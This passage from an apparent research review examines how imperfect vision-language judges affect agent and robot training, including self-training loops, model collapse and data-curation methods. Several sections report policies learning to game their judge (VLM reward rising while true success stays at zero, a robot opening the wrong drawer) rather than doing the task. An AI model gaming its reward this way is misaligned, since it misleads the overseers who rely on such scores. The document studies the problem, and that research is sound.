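| Screenshots and the agent's own text | 75 | 94 | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | 62 | 53 | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only, four unanimous votes | 51 | 32 | 27.2% |

The agent improved as the judge accepted fewer failures, even though the judge also missed more successes. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Their experiment is the most direct evidence for that claim in computer use. But the total number of errors also fell, from 119 to 81 for every 100 successes, so the agents may have improved simply because the judge was right more often. Between the last two rows, the judge missed about 11 more successes and accepted 21 fewer failures. The experiment suggests that this change helped overall, but it doesn't show that one false positive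 does more harm than one missed success. The differences between agents are also small and have no error bars.

There is a good reason to expect false positives to matter more on difficult tasks. ZeroGUI has the agent attempt each task 64 times and compares the rewards within the group. Each attempt receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its actions:

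A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the judge accepts only one of the 64 attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about 7.9, and each of the others gets about −0.13. A single false positive therefore dominates what the agent learns from a task it can't yet do. An accurate judge would have given all 64 attempts a reward of zero, and ZeroGUI would have skipped the task. If the judge accepts 63 attempts on an easy task and wrongly rejects one, the rejected success gets an advantage of about −7.9.

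ZeroGUI's main results contain another sign of false positives. Training raised the success rate of UI-TARS-7B-DPO from 17.7% to 20.2% on all 369 OSWorld tasks, and from 11.3% to 15.8% on the 339 that are possible. Its success rate therefore fell from about 90% to 70% on the other 30, which it should recognise as impossible and decline. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the VLM knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task.

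The first two rows of the table also bear on whether a judge should read the agent's text. Sun and colleagues found that removing all text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its list of actions lowered it by 1.8 points. Their judges received only the last five screenshots, so the list of actions was the main record of the earlier steps. ZeroGUI's judge received every screenshot, so the text added less information, and a false claim of success in it could still mislead the judge.

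*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) provides a second direct comparison, for a phone agent. An early judge passed an attempt if it met any one of several conditions. The developers replaced this with a list of conditions that all had to hold, tied each condition to a particular screenshot, and judged every attempt five times. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stricter rule from that of the repeated judging, but it shows that a better judge can improve the trained agent.

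*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers, cites a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges with accuracy of at least 92% improved it. These thresholds may not apply to other tasks, because accuracy depends heavily on the success rate. The review also describes a policy that learned to answer in Chinese when a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, an example of false negatives changing a policy's behaviour.

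Andrade and colleagues, who measured agreement bias, argue that false positives would probably harm a policy fine-tuned on them. However, they didn't train any agents on the judges' verdicts, and in their experiments the judge only gave feedback to an agent that was already trained.

| Agent and benchmark | No judge | Ordinary judge | Self-grounded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent, VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
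| UI-TARS, OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot policy, hanging a tool | 24% | 16% | 32% |

In these tests the judge could send an agent back to work when it stopped too early, or make the robot plan its movements again. In another test, the web agent wrote notes on its failures and used them in its next attempt. This raised its success rate by up to ten points with the self-grounded judge, but very little with the ordinary one. A judge that catches more failures is useful for this, but the agents' weights didn't change, so the results can't show how much damage a false positive does as training data. The robot figures also come from only 50 attempts per condition.

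### When the policy learns to satisfy the judge

A judge can do well on a fixed set of attempts and still be a poor source of reward. Suppose a robot has to fit a nut onto a peg. It succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 10% of ordinary failures, so the average reward is 0.44. If the judge also accepts 80% of attempts in which the robot only holds the nut above the peg, the average reward for holding it there is 0.80, almost twice as much. Reinforcement learning will make this behaviour common, even though it may have been too rare in the test set to affect the judge's measured accuracy.

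In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task where the only reward came from a vision-language model (VLM) that judged whether the robot had completed the task. Over five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object, and the policy learned to reach states that the VLM mistook for success.

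Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. It cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, so that most of the clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM studies the judge's mistakes on the clips and proposes a new instruction, which the system keeps if it raises the score

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

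The small weight on the second term makes avoiding false positives the priority. In a task where the robot moves a can, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The system had chosen the instruction using these same clips, so the zero false positive rate may not hold on new ones. In addition, all the negative examples were early parts of successful attempts, not failures that a policy might produce while learning.

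The training results are better evidence. With the same VLM, policies trained with the rewritten instructions generally did better than those trained with the original ones, by up to 40 points in simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20 points higher after about 100 attempts, and similar to that of a policy trained with a hand-written success test. A judge that missed almost a third of successes could therefore be more useful than one that recognised every success. This supports ZeroGUI's conclusion, although the total number of errors probably fell here too, because unfinished moments far outnumber finished ones.

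Better general-purpose models don't remove the problem. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, using only a model's estimates of progress as the reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5's estimates and on five with Gemini's. In most failures, estimated progress was high but true success was low. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects, and gave credit when an object was merely close to its goal. With the paper's own reward model, trained for the purpose, the robots reached the same rate on 24 tasks. The remaining failures were usually due to rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

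Models that judge robots' attempts reject successes as well as accepting failures. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

A judge makes mistakes partly because it doesn't know what the finished task should look like. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM a picture of the completed task along with the first image and the image to be judged. This raised its accuracy on a tap-closing task from 42% to 100%. The choice of image also mattered. The VLM recognised only 20% of successes when the robot's arm was far from its position in the demonstrations, but all of them when it was close.

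Their system therefore compares each attempt with a generated video of success and has the VLM judge only the image most similar to the video. Attempts that never come close to the video receive no success reward. Policies trained this way beat those trained with five other model-based rewards on 12 simulated tasks and did better than the baselines on three real ones. The system also rewards the robot for following the generated video, so better success judgments explain only part of the gain. The filter may reject a valid solution that looks different from the video.

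## Do errors grow when each round of training feeds the next?

Developers can repeat the cycle of labelling and training, which is called self-training. A policy attempts a set of tasks, a success judge selects the attempts to keep, and training on those attempts produces a new policy, which makes the next set of attempts. The new trajectories can either replace the old ones or be added to them. A mistake that passes selection in one round affects the policy that generates the next round's data, so a small error could grow. The policy also learns from its good attempts, so it could improve instead, and experiments have found both outcomes.

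### Model collapse

The best-known warning concerns models that generate text or images. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) describes earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, showing that a generative model trained repeatedly on its own output can drift away from the real data. Researchers call this model collapse. In the simplest case, the mean and variance of a normal distribution are estimated from 100 real measurements. In each later round, 100 new numbers drawn from the estimated distribution replace the old ones, and the mean and variance are estimated again. The standard variance estimate is on average 1% too low, so after t rounds the expected variance is 0.99ᵗ times the true one, or 37% of it after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Rare values disappear early, because a sample of 100 often contains none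 of them and the next model can't recover values missing from its data.

Keeping the old data largely prevents this. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if each new batch is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times the true variance, where n is the number of real measurements at the start. With 100 measurements, the lower limit is 98%, however much generated data is added.

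Accumulation limits the damage, but the estimate approaches the truth only if new real data keep arriving. Turgeman and Tirer give an exact condition for the case where each batch mixes real and generated samples and the model treats them alike. The estimated distribution converges to the true one if and only if this sum grows without limit:

Σ (1 − αₜ) · bₜ / Nₜ₊₁, summed over all rounds t

Here αₜ is the expected share of the batch that is generated, bₜ is the batch's size, and Nₜ₊₁ is the pool's size after the batch is added. Each term in the sum is the fraction of the pool made up of that round's new real data. If all batches are the same size, bₜ/Nₜ₊₁ shrinks like 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum behaves like 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimate converges to the truth. If the real share itself shrinks like 1/t, the sum stays finite and the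 estimate does not converge to the truth.

Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. When the generated share α of each batch is more than half, the squared error of the estimated mean after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−2(1−α)). With 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds.

### How an agent's data differ

Unlike the generative models in this theory, which produce whole samples, an agent produces only its actions. If a policy clicks on a menu to find an export command, the real program determines what the menu contains. A trajectory therefore carries new information about the environment even when the policy chose every action. But the policy collects no data from situations it no longer reaches, so rare ones can still drop out of the training data.

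The theory also assumes that generated samples enter the pool at random, whereas an agent's attempts first have to pass a judge. Suppose each new policy exactly reproduces the mix of attempts that the judge accepted from the last one. If a behaviour c has share p(c), the judge accepts it with probability a(c), and the average acceptance rate is ā, its share in the next round is

p′(c) = p(c) · a(c) / ā

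A behaviour becomes more common whenever the judge accepts it more often than average. For example, an agent that has to change a setting might succeed in 20% of attempts, and the judge might accept 90% of those. In 70% of attempts it fails obviously, and the judge accepts 10% of those. In the other 10% it changes the setting but doesn't save it, and the judge accepts 95% of those.

| Round | Success | Obvious failure | Setting not saved |
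|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 62% | 3% | 35% |
| 3 | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| 10 | 54% | 0% | 46% |

The success rate triples in three rounds, but attempts that leave settings unsaved also become more common from the start. Once the obvious failures have gone, these attempts slowly replace the successes. This later decline can't be predicted from the judge's average accuracy on the original attempts, which was 82%. If the judge had accepted every kind of failure at the same rate, and successes at a higher rate, the success rate would have kept rising.

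*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* tests how much it matters which attempts a judge gets wrong. In its simulations, a robot arm stacks a cube or puts it in a tray, and training repeatedly refits a simple controller to the attempts that a vision-language model accepts. One judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, often accepted cubes that had landed on the table behind the tray. After six rounds, the robot left the cube there in 15.4% of attempts and succeeded in 75.8%. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the verdicts separately among the successes and the failures, which kept the number of wrong verdicts in each group but broke their link to particular situations. With shuffled verdicts, the cube landed behind the tray in only 1.2% of attempts, and the robot succeeded in 92.8%.

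The effect was clear in four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and small or uncertain in the others. An earlier version of the experiment covered seven combinations in which the judge had a known weakness. In six of them, the failures the judge tended to accept became rarer than at the start. In the seventh, they rose by 7.8 percentage points. An imperfect judge therefore usually slowed the removal of these failures but did not make them more common.

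### An agent that became a worse teacher

Repeated training can leave an agent worse than it was with no training. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft crafting. After each attempt, the agent's model writes a short summary with a plan and mistakes to avoid. As in Feng and colleagues' navigation system, the model with this extra information teaches a copy without it. The copy then collects new trajectories, which replace the old ones, and becomes the next teacher.

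Jin and colleagues ran three such cycles of 30 updates each. ReSAIL is an addition to SDPO and OEL, two existing methods of this kind. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld tasks that differ from those in training. Before training, the model completed 57.0% of these tasks.

| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own successful attempts | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
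| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Across two model sizes and three tests, OEL finished below its first-cycle result in all six cases, and SDPO did so in five. Imitating successful attempts was steadier but gained little. On TextCraft, it lowered the larger model's score from 66.0% after one cycle to 58.7% after three.

Jin and colleagues propose that this happens because the student loses the ability to use the summaries, an ability it needs as the next teacher. To measure the loss, they gave successive versions of the smaller Qwen3-4B the same tasks and summaries. Without protection against the loss, the success rate with summaries fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third, about the same as the rate without summaries.

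ReSAIL makes two main changes. It trains the student mainly on the steps where the summary most alters the teacher's predictions, by default the top 5% in ALFWorld. It also adds a penalty, called retention, when the student's predictions with a summary drift from the teacher's. With OEL, selecting steps this way raised Qwen3-4B's first-cycle success from 47.1% to 61.5%, but success still fell to 37.8% by the third cycle, slightly below the untrained model's. The full method, which adds the retention penalty and gives each trajectory equal weight, reached 67.2%.

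One control casts some doubt on the proposed cause. When the penalty applied to the student's predictions without a summary, third-cycle success was almost the same, at 65.9%. That student avoided the collapse even though summaries no longer helped it (it completed 62.2% of tasks with them). Limiting how much the model changes in each cycle may therefore matter more than preserving its skill as a teacher. The reported variation comes from sampling the finished agents' answers, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

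### A robot policy that kept improving

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) reports steady gains from a system called ORCHID. Its planner generates a sequence of images showing intermediate goals, and its controller moves a simulated robot arm towards each one. Training starts with 150 human demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a light. In each round, the policy gets up to five tries from each starting situation, and ORCHID keeps the first success. ORCHID uses the simulator to check for success, so false positives from a VLM don't affect the results.

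Grislain and colleagues compared two ways of training on new trajectories. One added them to the old trajectories and retrained the policy from scratch, while the other discarded the old trajectories and fine-tuned the current policy on the new ones. The table shows how often the robot completed five tasks in a row.

| Data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trajectories join the old | 29.2% | 54.0% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
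| New trajectories replace the old | 29.2% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 57.3% |

Accumulating worked better, as the theory suggests. However, the replacing version also received far fewer training updates, which Grislain and colleagues acknowledge may be why it levelled off.

They also checked whether the policy was narrowing to situations it had already mastered. They reduced the starting states of successful attempts to a few dimensions and measured the area these states enclosed, which grew from 79.7 to 85.6, 90.7 and finally 94.5. This growth is weaker evidence against narrowing than it looks. The paper lists one area per training dataset, and if each dataset includes all the earlier ones, the area could hardly have shrunk. The area also depends only on the most extreme states, so it can grow while most new attempts cluster in the middle.

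ORCHID normally starts two thirds of its new trajectories on these tasks from situations in which earlier trajectories ended, such as a table with the drawer already open. When Grislain and colleagues used only the simulator's standard starting states, with the same number of trajectories per task, one round of the replacing version raised success on the first task from 83.9% to 88.5% but lowered success at five tasks in a row from 29.2% to 15.1%. Every trajectory in the data was a real success, but the policy got worse at long sequences because the data no longer included the situations that arise partway through.

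ORCHID also worked when the first policy was weak. On a simpler set of block tasks with only ten demonstrations per task, the success rate rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten rounds. The method stalls if the first policy almost never succeeds, since a policy with a 1% success rate has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the task

An agent's reasoning can also narrow while still looking varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They studied language-model agents that learned puzzles, navigation and mathematics by reinforcement learning, with new attempts in every round. Developers often monitor such training with entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. The entropy of the reasoning Z has two parts:

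H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning Z varies when the agent repeats the same task X. I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much you can learn from the reasoning about which task the agent was doing. An agent that begins every puzzle with one of fifty stock plans, chosen at random, has a high H(Z | X) but an I(X; Z) of zero.

To estimate the second part, Wang and colleagues test whether the model gives a piece of reasoning the highest probability under the task that produced it or under another task in the batch. This measure fell early in training, before success rates did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a modest correlation of 0.39 with final success, whereas higher entropy went with slightly lower success (correlations of −0.11 to −0.14).

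They propose that the cause is a lack of contrast between attempts. As in ZeroGUI, the agent learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns little when their rewards are similar. Other parts of the training objective, which keep its outputs varied and close to the original model, still act with the same strength on every task and gradually erase the differences between its responses to different tasks. In support of this, agents trained only on the tasks with the most varied rewards did best, and performance fell steadily as the rewards became more uniform.

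Wang and colleagues therefore skip the tasks with the least varied rewards in each round. With a standard training algorithm and Qwen2.5-3B, this raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, mostly because success at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. Skipping tasks helped less with some other algorithms, and its advantage disappeared when the environment was very random. An inconsistent judge could probably cause the same problem, since its errors would make rewards vary on tasks where the attempts were equally bad.

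### What separates growth from collapse?

Replacing old data can't fully explain the decline. ORCHID improved for three rounds while discarding its earlier trajectories, and the ALFWorld agent that imitated its own successes also improved. Both learned from attempts that the environment had confirmed as successful. OEL and SDPO learned from the predictions of a teacher that changed in every cycle, with no such check on those predictions. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this difference caused the decline, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether keeping earlier trajectories would have prevented it.

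Correct verdicts aren't enough either, as ORCHID's loss on long sequences shows. As a policy improves, its old tasks also provide fewer and fewer useful comparisons. A reward of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the variance falls from 0.25 at 50% success to about 0.05 at 95%. To keep improving, the loop probably needs new situations and harder tasks as well as a reliable judge.

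### Self-improvement in SIMA 2

Google DeepMind built a loop of this kind for *SIMA 2*, its agent for 3D games. One Gemini model uses the current state of the game to set a task that the agent can probably achieve. SIMA 2 attempts it, and Gemini scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent trains on its own scored attempts. The task setter can also use the agent's results to choose tasks that practise its weak skills, which should help keep the data varied.

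The developers tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. They first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and putting out a campfire, so that changes in the tasks could not be mistaken for better play. Scores rose over successive rounds until the agent scored above 50 on every task, and on some it scored higher than human reference players.

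Because Gemini supplied both the training signal and the scores, higher scores could mean better play, or play that Gemini rates more generously. Comparing the agent with people doesn't settle this, since Gemini scored the people too. Gemini's instructions also penalise unnecessary actions, so a person who looked around before picking the berries might score lower than an agent that walked straight to them. The developers had adjusted the instructions to match human preferences, but they used a small set of recordings made before the agent had learned from the scores. Models often approve failed attempts, so some of the rise in scores could come from false positives.

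Progression through the game is a useful separate test because the game, not Gemini, decides whether the player has reached a milestone, so an agent can't pass by making a video look convincing. Progression also requires several skills in sequence, and ORCHID's policy failed at this when its data covered too few situations. But progression would not show that Gemini scored each task correctly, since an agent could advance with a few real skills while other scores were inflated.

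### A better policy can be harder to judge

A judge's error rate can change even if the judge does not. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of easy failures and 90% of hard ones. If a policy produces 100 easy failures and 50 hard ones, the judge accepts about 50 of the 150, or a third. If training leaves ten of each, the judge accepts only about ten, but that is nearly half of the 20 that remain.

The cube experiments showed this pattern, which *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* calls coverage shift. In one common failure, the robot holds the cube over the tray without letting go. If the cube is below the tray's rim, a low camera can't see the gap underneath. The researchers trained the policy only on successes confirmed by the simulator and recorded the VLM's verdicts without using them. The table shows how many of these failures the VLM accepted in 10,000 attempts by each policy.

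| Position of the held cube | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the rim | 66 of 1,093 | 4 of 84 |
| Below the rim | 431 of 499 | 82 of 91 |
| Total | 497 of 1,592 | 86 of 175 |

The policy's overall success rate rose from 67% to 97%, and accepted failures of this type fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the VLM accepted 49% of the failures of this type that still occurred, up from 31%. Its acceptance rate at each height hardly changed. The overall rate rose because the failures had shifted to heights where the VLM was more likely to accept them.

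A developer who relied on the VLM judge's old error rate would underestimate how often the trained policy fails. The judge rejected 89 of the policy's failures. If it still caught 69% of failures, as it did before training, there would have been about 129 failures in total, but there were 175.

The finding comes from one judge, one task and one camera angle. Averaged over 20 runs, the accepted share rose by 18.9 percentage points. A control experiment that refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, accounted for 10.3 of those points. The controller used the same height settings for releasing the cube and for holding it, so learning to place the cube lower probably also lowered the cube in failed attempts. A neural network might not link the two heights.

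### When the judge's scores train the policy

The coverage-shift paper names *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) as its closest comparison. In *CriticHack*, the judge does influence training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates videos of robots. They tracked how often the policy opened the upper drawer instead. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

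| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another rating model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In the cube experiments, accepted failures became rarer in absolute terms, but here the judge's mistake made a failure more common, while the rising success rate made training appear to be going well. The same thing happened on a real robot, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the original policy, 10.0% after training with the simulator's record and 24.2% after training with Robometer.

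Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, as it scored a success above a failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, accuracy fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most of the other failures made no progress and were easy to recognise.

To explain which failures grow, Luo and colleagues use a standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. The best policy gives each trajectory τ, with reward r(τ), a probability proportional to

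π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. This is the earlier rule for acceptance rates, with scores in place of verdicts. Robometer gave the wrong drawer an average of 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes should increase, and both did. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring outcome matters most, and if that is a failure, success eventually falls.

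A developer can apply this rule before training by labelling a few hundred attempts from the initial policy and comparing the average scores. The rule's predictions held in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of those predictions in advance. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often. The rate of wrong-block stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

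They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they return every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original position, render the images again and have Robometer score the new images. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9, close to the results with the simulator's own record. This fix isn't possible with ordinary recordings of a real robot, but a person can still do the check by watching the attempts and labelling them. The mix of failures can change as the policy improves, so a developer who trains in rounds would need to repeat the check on new attempts.

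## Which methods find bad labels, and how much do they help?

People can find bad labels by watching recordings, but they can check only a small number. Automatic methods inspect each recording or estimate how it affects the policy. A developer can also compare some labels with an independent source, or test the trained policy for unwanted behaviour. Most published gains come from experiments on demonstrations of uneven quality, not on labels made by models. The clearest test on model-made labels showed a useful gain when other training data was scarce and almost none when it was more plentiful.

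### Asking a VLM whether a video is good

The simplest check is to give a VLM the rules and the video and ask whether the recording should enter the dataset. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes how this failed at Scale, which has the same commercial interest here as in its captioning tests.

Reviewers had rejected 292 of 4,088 robot demonstrations (7.1%), so a check that passed everything would have been 92.9% accurate. The VLM caught more of the bad demonstrations when it received whole videos, but it rejected too many good ones. With only a few frames from each video, it kept more of the good demonstrations but missed most of the bad ones. A second pass by the same model made its judgments more cautious but did not make them more useful.

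Choghari and colleagues blame the breadth of the question. A recording can be bad because the camera failed, the task stopped early or an object fell out of reach, and detecting each fault takes different evidence. Many rejected videos looked fine until the last few frames turned green, and a model that samples frames may miss those. When the team included the final frames and asked only about camera faults, the VLM caught most of the colour faults and raised fewer false alarms than a simple image-processing script.

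For videos from wearable cameras, simple measurements told bad clips from good ones better than a VLM did. A small statistical model using 120 features, such as blur and clip length, had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it had an 80% chance of ranking a random bad clip below a random good one. Adding a VLM's answers raised the AUC by less than 0.001.

Faults that depend on the meaning of the task were still hard to detect. When the system approved half of all clips without review, it missed 4% of the clips with wrongly placed hands and 17% of those in which the person leaned on something for support. When it approved 70%, it missed 52% of the leaning clips. The hardest clips made no sense as a task, such as one of a person spraying a knife instead of sharpening it. The motion, lighting and length were all normal. Wrong instructions are probably hard to detect too, because the video itself looks normal.

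### Models trained to recognise progress and failure

A developer can instead train a model for the purpose. One such model is Robometer, which gave the wrong drawer almost the same score as the right one in the *CriticHack* experiments. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million trajectories. It learns from successful demonstrations to predict progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no such progress labels, so it also learns to predict which of two videos better carries out an instruction. Some pairs are artificial, such as a video and a copy that runs partly backwards.

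The comparisons made a large difference. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ordered failed, clumsy and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. GVL, which needs no special training, prompts a general VLM to estimate the progress in each of the shuffled frames. It scored 0.19 with GPT-5 mini.

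The best evidence that Robometer can choose training data comes from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. For each of two tasks, the model picked the 100 segments that best matched the instruction, and Liang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on them. The policies succeeded in 65% and 70% of trials, on average 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative method. The other methods also picked mostly relevant segments, but more of those segments showed failed or clumsy attempts.

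Robometer works from eight sampled frames, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare or subtle failures. The drawer experiments suggest that it can also miss failures that are neither rare nor subtle, such as opening the wrong drawer.

Two other detectors learn from failures that researchers created by altering successful attempts. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues built more than 36,000 examples for *Guardian*, some by preventing a simulated gripper from closing. When their model checked each step of a robot's work and could make it retry, the success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%. In one published example, the model mistakenly accepted a failed grasp.

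In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) focus on recordings in which the robot does something sensible but different from what it was asked to do, such as turning a block right instead of left. They trained a VLM on correct demonstrations, half of them paired with an instruction from a similar task. The model reached 90% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots.

These figures measure detection and recovery. Cleaning a dataset is harder because bad demonstrations are usually a small minority. Suppose a detector classifies 74% of both good and bad demonstrations correctly, and 71 of 1,000 demonstrations are bad, the proportion at Scale. Filtering removes about 53 bad demonstrations and 242 good ones, or more than four good ones for each bad one. The share of bad demonstrations falls from 7.1% to 2.6%.

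### Tracing a failure back to the training data

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses them to score each demonstration by its effect on a robot's success.

The developer first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it m times. Each run i gets a return Rᵢ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The method then compares every action in a demonstration with every action in those runs. If (s, a) is a state and action from the demonstration, and (s′, a′) a state and action from a run, the influence of the first on the second is

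φ(s′, a′; s, a) = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ℓ is the training loss on the demonstrated action, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The product −C⁻¹∇ℓ(s, a) gives the direction the weights would move if the demonstrated action counted a little more. Multiplying it by the gradient of the log-probability of the action the robot took gives the change in that log-probability. A positive value means the demonstration made that action more likely.

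The score of a demonstration ξ is

score(ξ) = (1/m) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ / H) · Σ φ(s′, a′; s, a)

The inner sum covers every pairing of an action from run i with an action from ξ, and H is the number of steps in a run. Suppose the inner sums, divided by H, are 0.4 and 0.1 for two successful runs and 0.8 for a failed one. The score is (0.4 + 0.1 − 0.8)/3 = −0.1. The demonstration contributed more to the failure than to the successes, so it is a candidate for removal. The developer removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores and trains a new policy on the rest.

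In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the bin into place, and the rest involved picking it up first. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. After curation, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. In a second task, which was to pull a book from a shelf, the success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

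None of the sliding demonstrations was mislabelled. CUPID measures whether data helps under the test conditions, not whether it is correct, and Agia and colleagues tested it on demonstrations of mixed quality and strategy rather than on labels from models. A habit that doesn't affect success gets a score near zero, so the method would keep the Fara-1.5 teacher's redundant clicks. It would also miss an error in a situation that none of the runs reached, and the real-robot tests used only 25 runs. CUPID also needs correct verdicts on the runs. If a VLM accepts a failed run, the return changes from −1 to 1, and the demonstrations that caused the failure are credited with a success.

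Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy. *DataMIL* (2025), which selects data with a related technique, takes several times as much computing as training on everything. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) proposes to avoid the extra training by running the data once through an existing policy. Other work has changed the score. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found the sum of influences unstable and uses the largest one instead, while *ATHENA* (2026) extends the approach to a VLA that performs many tasks.

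CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so it can keep many redundant ones. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for demonstrations that help with different runs. They chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks and combined them with ten real ones. The real demonstrations were a policy's own successful runs, which an operator confirmed, so this partly tests the method on machine-made actions. The table gives success rates on a real robot.

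| Simulated data used | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

Keeping a random half of the demonstrations made no difference on average, so the gain came from which ones were kept. The gain is very large, but Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the gap between simulation and reality, not to wrong labels.

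### Scores based on predictability

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations without running a policy. They use the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

The first term is high when the dataset contains many different actions, and the second is low when each state nearly determines the action. To estimate the score from a few hundred demonstrations, they compress the states and actions with neural networks and count how many other samples lie close to each one. They then average the result over each demonstration and remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages. They remove whole demonstrations rather than single steps because essential moments, such as closing a gripper, are often hard to predict.

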